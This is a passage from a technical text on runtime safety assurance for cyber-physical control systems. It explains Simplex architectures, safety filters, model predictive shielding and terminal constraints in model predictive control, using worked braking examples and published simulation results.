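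| Barrier certificate | Searches for a function that the fallback never increases | Sum-of-squares search needs polynomial equations and may fail or require extra margins |

### Handing control back

Early versions of Simplex could switch automatically only from the advanced controller to the fallback. According to Phan and colleagues, once the advanced controller had proposed an unrecoverable command, it stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This suited the original purpose, because the fallback was often the old controller, which could run the factory adequately while engineers repaired the new one. It works badly for a car whose fallback brakes to a stop, because the car can't continue its journey until someone re-enables the advanced controller.

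A reverse switching condition decides when the advanced controller gets control back. Returning control as soon as the advanced controller's next command would be recoverable is safe, because the induction in the previous section allows any amount of switching, but it can cause rapid switching, which engineers call chattering. Suppose that a car must not exceed 30 metres per second. The advanced controller always accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the fallback brakes at 6, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. At 29.8 metres per second, the next step would take the car to 30.1, so the fallback brakes it to 29.2. The advanced controller then takes it to 29.5 and back to 29.8, where the fallback takes over again. The cycle repeats, and the car brakes hard in one step out of every three. Chattering wears out machinery and tires passengers.

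The usual remedy is to make the reverse condition stricter than the opposite of the forward one. If the advanced controller gets control back only at 25 metres per second or below, the car brakes for 0.8 seconds and then accelerates for 1.6, so each cycle lasts 2.4 seconds instead of 0.3. A dwell time, the minimum period for which a controller must keep control, has the same effect if it is set to 0.8 seconds for the fallback. Only the fallback can safely have a dwell time, because one for the advanced controller would prevent the decision module from intervening when it needed to, and the safety proof would fail.

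Phan and colleagues use two reverse conditions. The first returns control to the advanced controller only if a simulation of that controller and the plant shows no switch to the fallback for a number of steps. This requires a working copy of the advanced controller, but an error in the simulation can only cause extra switching. The second condition requires a fixed margin from the switching boundary. They apply the second to a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, which must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. At top speed, the fallback takes over when the next step would leave an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and the advanced controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is five steps of travel at full speed.

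The reverse condition also affects the choice of fallback. If the rover's fallback only braked, the rover would stop near the obstacle and stay there, because its distance would never grow to 0.81 metres. So the fallback stops the rover, picks a safe direction at random, turns the rover that way and drives until the condition holds.

### Retraining after a takeover

If control returns to the same network unchanged, the network may repeat its mistake. In Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture, the advanced controller is a neural network that keeps learning while the fallback is in charge. At each step the network proposes a command, which is simulated instead of being sent to the plant. The training algorithm adjusts the network based on the simulated result, with a large penalty if the resulting state would have been unrecoverable. Retraining cannot weaken the safety guarantee because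 the decision module still checks every command.

Penalising a network for unrecoverable commands can teach it to avoid them. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to control an inverted pendulum. In one, a safe command replaced each unrecoverable one and the network learned from the replacement, so training did little to discourage the bad command. In the other, the network learned from its own bad command and the penalty attached to it. They trained each network for a million steps and then tested it alone from 1,000 random starting states. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, typically within about 15 steps. The penalised networks completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing one.

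In the main rover experiment, the network first trained for 5 million steps to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Phan and colleagues then ran the whole architecture from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and was in control for about 71,000 steps, each producing one update to the network. To measure the effect of these updates, they tested successive versions of the network without the fallback, each from the same 1,000 starting points.

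| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Another 3 million steps of ordinary training improved the network less than these 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining's focus on the states that the system actually visits. Progress was uneven, since the number of runs that timed out rose before it fell. The obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, so the figures measure only how well the network learned one course.

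Their other main case study is a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and the controller cannot take a dose back, so the fallback switches the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Before retraining, the network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and afterwards in none. Because they started with a poor network, the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how much a good one would gain. The guarantee also covers only low blood sugar. A state counts as recoverable if blood sugar will not fall below 4 millimoles per litre with the pump off, even if it rises above the safe maximum of 11.

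### Several components and several machines

A factory or vehicle may have many controllers, each with its own fallback. Sha and colleagues' 1995 design already divided a plant into modules that could each have a safety unit. But the proof for one fallback may depend on what another component does.

Suppose a delivery robot must always keep enough charge to return to its dock. The navigation component's fallback drives it straight home, and the proof that it will have enough charge assumes the motors use at most 50 joules per metre. The motor component also has a fallback, which uses 70 joules per metre. The robot is 100 metres from its dock with 6,000 joules left when both fallbacks take over. It needs 7,000 joules, so it stops before it gets home, although each fallback did what its designers intended.

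Component-based Simplex addresses this with contracts. Each component has a guarantee, which must hold whichever of its controllers is acting, and a list of assumptions about the other components. For the robot, the motor component has to guarantee 70 joules per metre, and the navigation component has to turn back sooner. Two components may also rely on each other without circular reasoning if each guarantee for the next step relies only on what the others have guaranteed up to now. The proof then proceeds by induction over the steps, as it does for a single machine.

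The Simplex architecture can also be applied to sensors. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) used Simplex principles to redesign the camera system that located model cars in a testbed where the cars sometimes collided. In trials, the redesigned system identified and located the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. It also reported a confidence level, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

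When there are several machines, one machine's fallback may not be enough to keep it safe. If two cars that can brake at 6 metres per second squared are heading towards each other on a narrow road, each at 20 metres per second, each needs 33.3 metres to stop, so the gap between them must be at least 66.7 metres when they start braking. If only one brakes, the other still hits it. Whether one car's state is recoverable therefore depends on both cars' positions and speeds, and on both having a working fallback.

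In Mehmood and colleagues' distributed Simplex architecture, the decision module assumes worst-case behaviour from neighbouring machines, so it sometimes requires a larger gap than necessary. Suppose the module is deciding whether one of the cars can coast for a tenth of a second. Coasting would use up 2 metres of the spare distance, and the other car might accelerate fully, which would use another 3. The module therefore requires a gap of 71.7 metres. If it had the other car's command and that command was to brake, 68.7 metres would be enough. A central module that received both commands could avoid the extra 3 metres, but the cars would then depend on a communication link.

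If neither car's command passes the check, both brake and stop in time. If one car's command passes, the check has already allowed for the worst the other car could do. This holds only if every machine follows the scheme, because a vehicle without its own fallback isn't guaranteed to brake.

### Switching, filtering and blending

Classic Simplex replaces the advanced controller's command entirely, whereas a safety filter changes it as little as possible to keep the system safe. At every step, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one. With the 30-metre-per-second speed limit, a car at 29.8 whose advanced controller commands an acceleration of 3 would get an acceleration of 2 and reach exactly 30. The filter would then reduce each command to zero, so the car would stay at the limit without chattering and lose almost no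 time.

Filtering is useful when the advanced controller is nearly right, because a small correction lets it continue its task. One advantage of switching is that less has to be trusted. A filter adds an optimiser that must finish on time in every step, and its designers must prove that a permitted command always exists within the plant's physical limits. Simplex doesn't need to search for a permitted command because the fallback's own command always qualifies.

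A fallback can also do things that a small correction cannot, such as making the rover stop, turn and drive away. Yang and colleagues similarly criticise one filter for teams of robots as less flexible than Simplex because it relies on a single controller. A filter may also let a faulty controller hold the plant at the edge of what is allowed. In the example, the car stays at 30 metres per second for as long as the controller keeps demanding more speed, so even a small error in the speed sensor would make the car break the limit repeatedly. A fallback with a strict reverse condition slows the car to well below the limit before it hands back control.

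In Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the networks that learned from corrected commands performed badly. This result concerns which commands a network should learn from. It isn't evidence against filters, because a filter can correct a command before it reaches the plant while the network trains on the original.

Blending, which lies between the two approaches, sends the plant a weighted average of both controllers' commands, with more weight on the fallback near the boundary. With 8/9 of the weight on the advanced controller, the speed-limited car gets 8/9 × 3 − 1/9 × 6 = 2, the same as with the filter. But an average of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the advanced controller would steer left around an obstacle and the fallback would steer right, their average steers straight into it. A blending design therefore has to check the blended command and, if it fails, put all the weight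 on the fallback.

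## Checking the fallback while the system runs

The designs in the previous section require engineers to prove, before the machine runs, that the fallback works from every state the decision module might accept. When the plant or its safety rules are nonlinear, there is no direct way to do this, as Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*. While a car is moving, its computer only has to check, at each step, whether the fallback would work from the state the car is about to enter. It can often do this by simulation in a few milliseconds, so engineers can use a fallback that nobody has verified in advance, such as a neural network or an optimiser.

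### A stored plan

In the Black-Box Simplex Architecture, the decision module always holds a complete plan for keeping the system safe. A plan is a finite list of commands. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller builds a candidate plan, which starts with that command and continues with commands of its own.
3. The decision module simulates the candidate. If it keeps the system safe for good, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the simulation takes too long, the stored plan stays.
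4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and deletes it from the list. When only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it at every later step.

Suppose the car from the earlier sections, which can brake at 6 metres per second squared, is travelling at 20 metres per second, 42 metres from the wall. The advanced controller commands full acceleration. The fallback's candidate plan is one step of acceleration followed by full braking, which stops the car after 36.4 metres, so the module stores the plan and the car accelerates. One step later, the car is 40 metres from the wall at 20.3 metres per second, and the advanced controller commands acceleration again. A bug now makes the fallback propose braking at only 3 metres per second squared. That plan would need more than 70 metres to stop the car, so the module rejects it and continues with the stored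 plan, whose next command is full braking. The car can still stop 5.6 metres from the wall, although both controllers made a mistake.

The safety proof is another induction. Mehmood and colleagues call a plan permanently safe if, whatever the disturbances, the system stays in the safe set while it executes the plan and then repeats the last command forever. Engineers supply one such plan for the starting state. For a parked car, the plan can be to stay parked. The module replaces the stored plan only with another permanently safe one. After the plant executes the first command of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the next state. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe at every step, and because the plant executes only commands from stored plans, it stays in the safe set.

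Because the last command repeats forever, every plan must end in a state that engineers already know is permanently safe, such as parked. A finite simulation is then enough to check the plan, as with the backup sets described earlier.

A module that rejected every candidate would also satisfy the safety proof, but the car would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The advanced controller stays in control if its commands always leave some permanently safe plan available, the fallback always finds such a plan when there is one, and the module accepts every such plan. In practice, optimisers miss some of these plans and cautious checks reject others, but in this architecture that reduces performance, not safety.

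### Robots and fighter aircraft

In the first of two simulated case studies, robots start at rest on a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each has to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another. Both controllers use model predictive control, in which an optimiser plans a short sequence of commands, the system executes the first, and the optimiser plans again. The advanced controller steers the robots towards their targets and the fallback steers them out of the circle. Sheikhi and colleagues cut the optimisers' computation short so that both controllers would sometimes fail.

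At the eleventh step of a run with seven robots, the fallback proposed a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The module rejected it and used the stored plan, which kept the robots apart. In a run with twelve robots, the module rejected ten proposed plans. Every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

This version switches all the robots to the stored plan even if only two are in conflict. In crowded runs, the fallback pushed every robot outwards, the advanced controller brought them back into the same conflict, and the cycle repeated. To prevent this, Sheikhi and colleagues switch one robot at a time to its part of the stored plan and check the mixture again. In the worst case every robot ends up on the stored plan, which the module has already checked. They ran each version 20 times for 200 steps.

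| Robots | Reached their targets, all switching together | Reached their targets, switching one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

By this measure, the successful run with twelve robots was unusual.

The second case study simulates groups of F-16s, each modelled with 16 state variables, flying at 807 feet per second from the edge of a circle towards the opposite side. The advanced controller sends them all straight through the centre. The fallback is a set of neural networks that imitate a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system has involved only two aircraft, and nobody has proved that the networks prevent collisions. In the first stored plan, every aircraft flies in clockwise circles forever. The decision module makes a new choice every two seconds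 and enforces a separation of 1,500 feet.

With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe, at least 5,342 feet apart, but sent them on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart and fly much straighter paths. With seven aircraft, Sheikhi and colleagues changed the required separation to 1,000 and then 500 feet by changing the module's check. The original system would have needed new calculations and retrained networks. With fifteen, the aircraft formed something like a roundabout without being programmed to, and the closest pair passed 1,500.5 feet apart.

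A half-foot margin is enough here because the module predicts each flight with the same model that generates it. Real aircraft would deviate from the model by more than half a foot. Computing time is also a limitation. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but a single processor simulating fifteen in turn would run less than four times faster than real time. In a two-second period it could check about seven seconds of flight, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Simulating the aircraft in parallel would help.

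The two case studies use different tests for whether a plan's last state will stay safe. For the aircraft, the module requires that every pair has been moving apart for several seconds with their wings nearly level. This test is sound if the aircraft then fly straight, because two aircraft in straight, steady flight never approach each other again once they have begun to separate. For the robots, the module requires only that their final paths, extended as straight lines, do not cross. This is too weak, because a robot moving at 2 units per second could pass less than 1 unit behind another that is barely moving without their paths crossing. The aircraft test would reject that plan, because the two robots are still approaching each other when it ends.

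### Simulating a fallback that reacts

Model predictive shielding applies the same idea to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) splits the fallback into two parts. A recovery controller tries to bring the robot to rest, and a second controller keeps it there. For a running robot, the first would slow it to a standstill and the second would keep it upright.

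Before the learned controller's command goes through, the module simulates one step of it and then up to N steps of the recovery controller. The command passes if the simulated robot stays safe until it reaches a state that the second controller can hold. Otherwise the recovery controller acts. The recovery controller needs no proof and can be a trained network. Engineers have to verify only the second controller, and only near the resting state.

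Some resting states are unstable, such as a pole balanced upright on a cart. For these, Bastani uses a standard linear feedback controller and runs a sum-of-squares search, like the one for barrier certificates, to find the region in which it can hold the system. In his experiment, a learned controller had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. He trained it on runs of 200 steps, and over that length it was safe without the shield, which only made it slower. Over 1,000 steps, the learned controller alone was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded one was always safe. Without the recovery controller, the shielded cart barely moved, because it could never leave the small region that the linear controller could hold. The formal guarantee does not quite cover this experiment, because Bastani replaced the cart's equations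 with a polynomial approximation.

Bastani's module stores a rule for reacting to states instead of a list of commands, so the fallback can correct for small drifts. But his proof assumes that the plant follows the simulation exactly. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) addresses plants that move partly at random.

Shielding checks whether the fallback could safely take over after one more step, which can make a car stop needlessly. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second is approaching a railway crossing that starts 34 metres ahead and ends 44 metres ahead, and the only rule is that it must never stop on the tracks. It needs 33.3 metres to stop. If it drives on for a tenth of a second and then brakes, it stops 35.3 metres ahead, on the tracks. Shielding therefore makes it brake at once, even though it could drive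 on for 0.6 seconds before braking and stop 45.3 metres ahead, beyond the tracks.

The gatekeeper method, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou introduced in 2024, tries many times for switching to the fallback. Each candidate trajectory follows the advanced controller's plan until the switch and the fallback after that. The method commits to the best candidate that stays safe and ends in a backup set. If no candidate qualifies, it keeps the trajectory it committed to before. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that model predictive shielding is the special case of gatekeeper that tries only one switching time, the next step.

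With this extra freedom, the car's safety can depend on the advanced controller's plan. One step after the car commits to cross, the tracks start 32 metres ahead, and immediate braking would stop it on them. To stay safe, it must keep driving for another half second before braking. The module must therefore store that part of the plan and follow it even if the advanced controller changes its plan or crashes. It also needs a planned trajectory from the advanced controller, whereas Black-Box Simplex needs only the next command.

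Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove that a candidate that passes the finite check is safe for all later time, because it ends in a backup set. They also show how the module can calculate, as it runs, an upper limit on the performance lost. Until the switch, the system does exactly what the advanced controller planned, so any loss comes from deviating from that plan afterwards. In a simulated formation flight around areas that weapons could reach, gatekeeper found nearly optimal trajectories in 1 per cent of the time that a general-purpose optimiser took.

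### Reachable sets on model racing cars

Each of these simulations follows a single predicted future. If the sensors are imprecise or the plant is uncertain, the module has to compute a set of possible futures, as reachability analysis does, before the next command is due. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a small on-board computer can do this, using one-tenth-scale racing cars and a simulator.

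Twenty times a second, the module takes the steering and speed that the advanced controller chose, assumes they stay fixed for one second, and computes a chain of boxes that covers every position the car could reach. It does the same for the other cars, assuming they hold their course and speed. If a box touches an obstacle, the edge of the track or another car's boxes, the module repeats the calculation with time steps half as long, which makes the boxes fit more tightly. It stops when its time budget runs out, usually after 25 milliseconds. If the last set of boxes still shows a possible collision, a cautious controller that steers towards the widest gap takes over. The advanced controller gets control back after 30 safe checks in a row, or 1.5 seconds.

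Musau and colleagues tested three advanced controllers in the simulator: one that followed a fixed path, one that steered towards gaps, and a neural network that steered from camera images. Each drove five one-minute runs in each of 12 set-ups, which varied the speed, the number of other cars and whether there were obstacles, for a total of 60 minutes per controller. The published percentages correspond to these totals.

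| Advanced controller | Runs with a collision, alone | Runs with a collision, with the check and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The gap follower did worse with protection. It had ten collisions, all at the lowest speed with the smaller number of opponents, where it had none without protection. Musau and colleagues do not explain these collisions. They could remove every collision by making the check look more than one second ahead, but the fallback then took over much more often.

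On the cars' own computer, the calculation averaged about 10 milliseconds and exceeded its 25-millisecond limit in at most 0.03 per cent of checks. With a 10-millisecond limit, up to 1.6 per cent of checks ran over, or about 19 a minute. The computer ran ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program will run.

Uncertainty had a larger effect than computing time. When the module knew the car's position exactly and assumed no error in the model's parameters, the neural network drove 80 per cent of the time and the fallback drove the rest. Allowing for a 45 per cent error in the parameters reduced the network's share to 38 per cent. When the module also had to estimate the car's position from its sensors, the network's share fell from 77 to 1.6 per cent.

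Unlike the others, this check never simulates the fallback. It tests only whether the advanced controller's current command would cause a collision within one second. That is roughly the time these cars need to stop, but nothing shows that the fallback will stop them or steer them clear. Musau and colleagues say there is a proof for the reachability algorithm but not for the architecture as a whole, because they did not verify the fallback.

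### What engineers give up

Checking at run time works best when the surroundings are unknown in advance. Bastani points out that a proof made beforehand has to treat the positions of all obstacles as part of the state, which can make the proof intractable. A check at run time has to consider only the arrangement of obstacles the robot currently faces. It requires their positions, which Bastani assumes the module has.

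A missed deadline need not threaten safety if the module has a stored plan to fall back on. The module treats a late check as a failed one, and the plant follows the stored plan for another step. Sheikhi and colleagues describe this as turning a safety problem into a performance problem. The approach depends on a trusted timer and, as in classic Simplex, on isolating the unverified controllers from the module. If checks are often late, the system spends much of its time on the stored plan and may make little progress.

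The dependence on the model is harder to avoid. Sheikhi and colleagues correctly answer that proofs made beforehand also need an accurate model, but a stored list of commands cannot correct for the drift described in the first section. A modest margin can absorb the drift over a plan that reaches a parked state in three seconds, but not over one that takes a minute. Storing a feedback controller instead reduces the drift, but the module must then predict how that controller would respond to every possible error.

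Sheikhi and colleagues computed the reachable sets for seven robots with simple linear equations in about 2 milliseconds. They consider the same calculation currently intractable for large nonlinear plants, and their fifteen F-16s have 240 state variables. The aircraft result therefore shows that two faulty controllers can fly safely together when the module's model is exact, but not how much separation they would need when it is inexact.

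A proof made beforehand also shows engineers where the fallback works, so before building anything they can see how much room the advanced controller will have. With run-time checks, they find this out by running the system. Engineers could not have known from the safety theorem that thirteen robots would never reach their targets.

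## Terminal constraints in model predictive control

The robots in the previous section planned their movements with model predictive control (MPC), a method that developed in the process industries and now also controls robots and vehicles. At each step, the optimiser computes N commands that keep the predicted states in the safe set. The plant executes only the first command, and then the optimiser repeats the computation.

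A model predictive controller checks its commands against a model, but it can still need a fallback. Each plan covers only N steps, and a plan that is safe for all of them can end in a state from which a crash is inevitable.

### A planner that drives into the wall

In this example, the car from the earlier sections, which can brake at 6 metres per second squared, has a planner with half-second steps and a one-second horizon. The planner holds 20 metres per second for as long as it can, and its only constraint is that the car must not touch the wall during the plan. Each row in this table is half a second after the one above it.

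| Gap now | The planner's plan | Gap at the end of the plan | Can the car still stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Hold speed for 1 s | 20 m | Yes |
| 30 m | Hold speed for 1 s | 10 m | No |
| 20 m | Hold speed for 0.5 s, then brake fully | 0.75 m | No |
| 10 m | None | | No |

Stopping takes 33.3 metres, so the car can no longer avoid the crash at 30 metres. The planner still finds collision-free plans at 30 and 20 metres because the crash lies beyond its one-second horizon. At 10 metres, the car would travel 17 metres in the next second even under full braking, so the optimiser finds no plan. If the car brakes fully from that point, it hits the wall at 16.7 metres per second.

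A planner is recursively feasible if, whenever it finds an allowed plan, it will also find one at every later step. This planner does not have this property. *Recursive feasibility* gives a teaching example of the same failure in a model with two state variables, where the limits on the command are too tight.

Engineers can test a planner for this defect by searching for a counterexample, a state where the planner finds a plan, executes its first command and then finds no further plan. The planner is itself an optimiser, so the search is a bilevel program, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The search must also establish that no plan exists at the second step. If the constraints are linear, it can use Farkas' lemma, which states that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them, with non-negative weights, gives a contradiction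 such as 0 ≤ −1. *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) uses bilevel programming and Farkas' lemma to test for recursive feasibility.

### The terminal set and the shift argument

The usual remedy is a constraint on the last state of the plan. Engineers choose a terminal set, in which every plan must end, and a terminal controller, κ, that meets three conditions:

1. Every state in the terminal set is in the safe set.
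2. In every state of the terminal set, κ gives a command within the plant's limits.
3. That command leads to another state in the terminal set.

Together, these conditions make the terminal set forward invariant under κ. They also make the planner recursively feasible, as long as the model is exact.

To prove this, suppose the optimiser has found an allowed plan with the commands u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1). The plan takes the plant from its present state x₀ through x₁, x₂ and so on to x_N, which is in the terminal set. The plant executes u₀ and arrives at x₁. Now drop u₀ from the plan and append the terminal controller's command for the last state:

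u₁, u₂, …, u_(N−1), κ(x_N)

From x₁, the first N − 1 of these commands take the plant through x₂ to x_N, which are all safe because they were part of the old plan. By the third condition, the last command takes it from x_N to another state in the terminal set, which is safe by the first condition. The shifted list is therefore an allowed plan of N commands from x₁. So if an allowed plan exists at one step, one exists at the next, and by induction at every later step, even if the optimiser selects a different plan from the shifted one.

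For the car, the terminal set contains every state from which full braking can stop it before the wall, and the terminal controller brakes fully. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from the wall. The planner's two-step plan holds speed for half a second and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The plan is allowed because it ends with a gap of 30.25 metres and a speed of 19 metres per second, from which the car needs 30.1 metres to stop. After the first step the gap is 40 metres, and the shifted plan brakes at 2 and then fully, at 6. It ends with a gap of 21.5 metres and a speed of 16 metres per second, from which the car needs 21.3 metres to stop. With the terminal constraint, the planner cannot hold its speed at 40 metres, as it did in the table, because no plan that starts that way ends in the terminal set.

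In Simplex terms, the terminal controller is a fallback controller, and the terminal set is all or part of its recoverable set. The optimiser's search for a plan that satisfies the constraints serves the same purpose as the decision module's check.

Unlike the fallback controller in classic Simplex, the terminal controller may never act, because at each step a new plan replaces the old one before the terminal controller would take over. It may be needed only for the proof. But if the optimiser crashes or runs out of time, the plant can execute the rest of the last plan and then switch to the terminal controller, much as Black-Box Simplex uses its stored plan. The next state also need not be recoverable by the terminal controller alone, as it must be in classic Simplex. It is enough if N − 1 freely chosen commands can bring the plant into the terminal set.

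The shift argument requires that the new plan can reproduce the rest of the old one. To save computation, some planners use short steps for the near future and longer steps further ahead, and this requirement may then fail. For example, a plan with two half-second steps followed by two 2-second steps can change its command 3 seconds after the start. The next plan, which starts half a second later, can change its command 1.5 and 3.5 seconds after the original start, but not at 3, so it may be unable to reproduce the rest of the old plan. *Model Predictive Control with Models of Different Granularity* (2021) proves recursive feasibility for such a planner under extra assumptions, including that the coarse long-range model has an invariant set that matches the detailed model's.

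### Choosing where plans must end

The simplest terminal set is a single resting state. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, notes that this is enough for recursive feasibility but recommends a larger set, because a small one limits the states from which the planner can start. With a single resting state, recovering those states requires a longer horizon.

For the car, the corresponding choice is to require every plan to end at a standstill. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes 3.3 seconds, so a planner with a shorter horizon finds no plan at that speed, even if the wall is a kilometre away. A horizon of seven steps, or 3.5 seconds, is long enough to find a plan, but the car cannot hold its speed. After the first step, the plan has only 3 seconds left to stop, which is enough from at most 18 metres per second. The car therefore has to slow to 18 in the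 first step and cannot go faster after that, even on an empty road. An eighth step raises the limit to 21.

If plans may instead end in any state from which the car can still stop, a one-step horizon is enough for safety, because that terminal set already contains every state from which the car can avoid the wall. A longer horizon only improves the driving, for example by letting the car brake earlier and more gently.

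Someone must calculate the larger set. A formula gives it for the car, but for most plants calculating it means finding a recoverable set, with the difficulties described earlier. For a nonlinear plant, engineers often approximate the equations by linear ones near a resting state, design a linear controller for them, and use a small ellipsoid in which the approximation is good enough. The predictive controller can still start outside this ellipsoid if it can plan a path into it. For a linear plant with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, a terminal set with flat sides keeps the optimisation a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly, while an ellipsoid makes it somewhat harder to solve.

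A standstill has an advantage as a terminal constraint when engineers don't know the surroundings in advance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a robot's terminal set depends on the obstacles around it, just as the set of states from which the car can stop depends on where the wall is. A set calculated for one room may therefore not be valid in the next. But a parked car stays safe among any fixed obstacles, so a planner that always ends at a standstill needs to know only the area its plan passes through.

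Terminal conditions can also support planners that solve the optimisation only approximately. *Safe-by-Design* (2025) proves that with one such planner the plant never leaves a bounded set that satisfies a terminal condition, and that the approximate problem therefore has a solution at every later moment.

### Disturbances and softened constraints

The shift argument assumes that the plant arrives exactly where the plan predicted. In the example with a gap of 50 metres, suppose a slope pushes the car towards the wall at 0.3 metres per second squared during the first step. The car then has a gap of 39.96 metres and a speed of 20.15 metres per second. If it followed the rest of the old plan, braking at 2 metres per second squared, it would end 30.1 metres from the wall but need 30.6 metres to stop. That state is outside the terminal set, so the shifted plan is no longer allowed. Here the planner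 can find another plan by braking harder, but the proof no longer guarantees that one exists.

Robust MPC repairs the argument by tightening the constraints along the plan. The first planned state has to satisfy a slightly stricter limit than the real one, the second a stricter limit again, and so on. After one step, the second planned state becomes the first and only has to meet the first state's limit. The difference between the two limits absorbs the disturbance. The old plan does not cover the new last step, so there the terminal controller has to pull the state far enough into the terminal set to make up for the same disturbance. *Once upon a time step* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for recursive feasibility from the disturbance at a single step. Its design enforces only that an allowed command exists at the next step, the same simplification that makes the one-step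 check work in Simplex.

If a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound, the optimiser may still find no plan. Engineers therefore often soften some constraints, which lets the optimiser violate them for a large penalty. Suppose the car must stay at least 5 metres from the wall, but an unexpected slope means it can stop no more than 4 metres away. No plan satisfies a hard constraint, but with a softened one the optimiser can still stop the car, violating the constraint by 1 metre. Softening doesn't help a car that can no longer stop before the wall. From 30 metres at 20 metres per second, the car hits the wall at 6.3 metres per second even under full braking, which is the best plan available.

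### Planning without a terminal constraint

Terminal sets take work to design and can make the optimisation harder, so many engineers prefer to leave them out and plan further ahead. Without a terminal constraint, a planner accepts every state from which the plant can stay safe for N steps. These are the states that survive N rounds of the deletion procedure for computing the viability kernel. But executing the first command of a plan guarantees only that the plant can stay safe for another N − 1 steps. The planner is still recursively feasible if the Nth round deletes no states, because a plant that can stay safe for N − 1 steps can then also stay safe for N.

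A horizon of 3.5 seconds is slightly too short for a car that never exceeds 20 metres per second, although the car can stop in 3.3 seconds. If the gap is 43.1 metres, the planner can hold its speed for half a second and then brake for 3 seconds. The car covers 43 metres and ends 10 centimetres from the wall, still moving at 2 metres per second. One step into this plan, the gap is 33.1 metres and the car needs 33.3 to stop, so the planner has no allowed plan. A horizon of 4 seconds works because the plan still has 3.5 seconds to run after the first step, and the car can stay off the wall for that long only if it can stop.

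| Where plans must end | Horizon needed to hold 20 m/s safely | What engineers must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| At a standstill | 4 s | That a parked car stays parked |
| In any state from which the car can still stop | 0.5 s | The stopping distance at every speed |
| Anywhere short of the wall | 4 s | The longest time the car can need to stop |

For most plants, nobody knows the equivalent of the longest stopping time. General theorems guarantee that a sufficient horizon exists, though it may be long, and they usually also cover stability, meaning that the plant settles at a target state. *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, by Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, covers linear plants that some controller can stabilise, with quadratic costs and convex constraints. It shows that a long enough horizon works for any closed and bounded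 set of starting states in the interior of the viability kernel. Their *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* reaches a similar result for nonlinear plants that are sufficiently controllable near the target. A planner with too short a horizon gives no warning until it fails, as the car's did.

Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, review earlier methods that avoid terminal sets. One requires the whole safe set to be controlled invariant, which they consider very hard to ensure. Another avoids this requirement but typically needs a very long horizon. Their own planner looks N + M steps ahead and multiplies the cost of the last M steps by a factor λ. The cost is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The method requires a region near the target where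 planning M steps ahead makes the optimal M-step cost fall at every step by at least a fraction α of that step's cost. The region contains the states whose optimal M-step cost is at most some number β, and λ must be at least 1/α.

The proof shows that the best plan enters this region if its cost is low enough, even though no constraint requires it to. If the best plan is outside the region after N steps, it was never inside, because from any state inside, the planner could have finished at a cost of at most λβ. So each of the N steps cost at least d, the smallest possible cost of a step outside the region, and the last M steps cost more than λβ. If the best plan's total cost is at most N × d + λβ, it must therefore be inside the region after N steps, and the standard proof applies.

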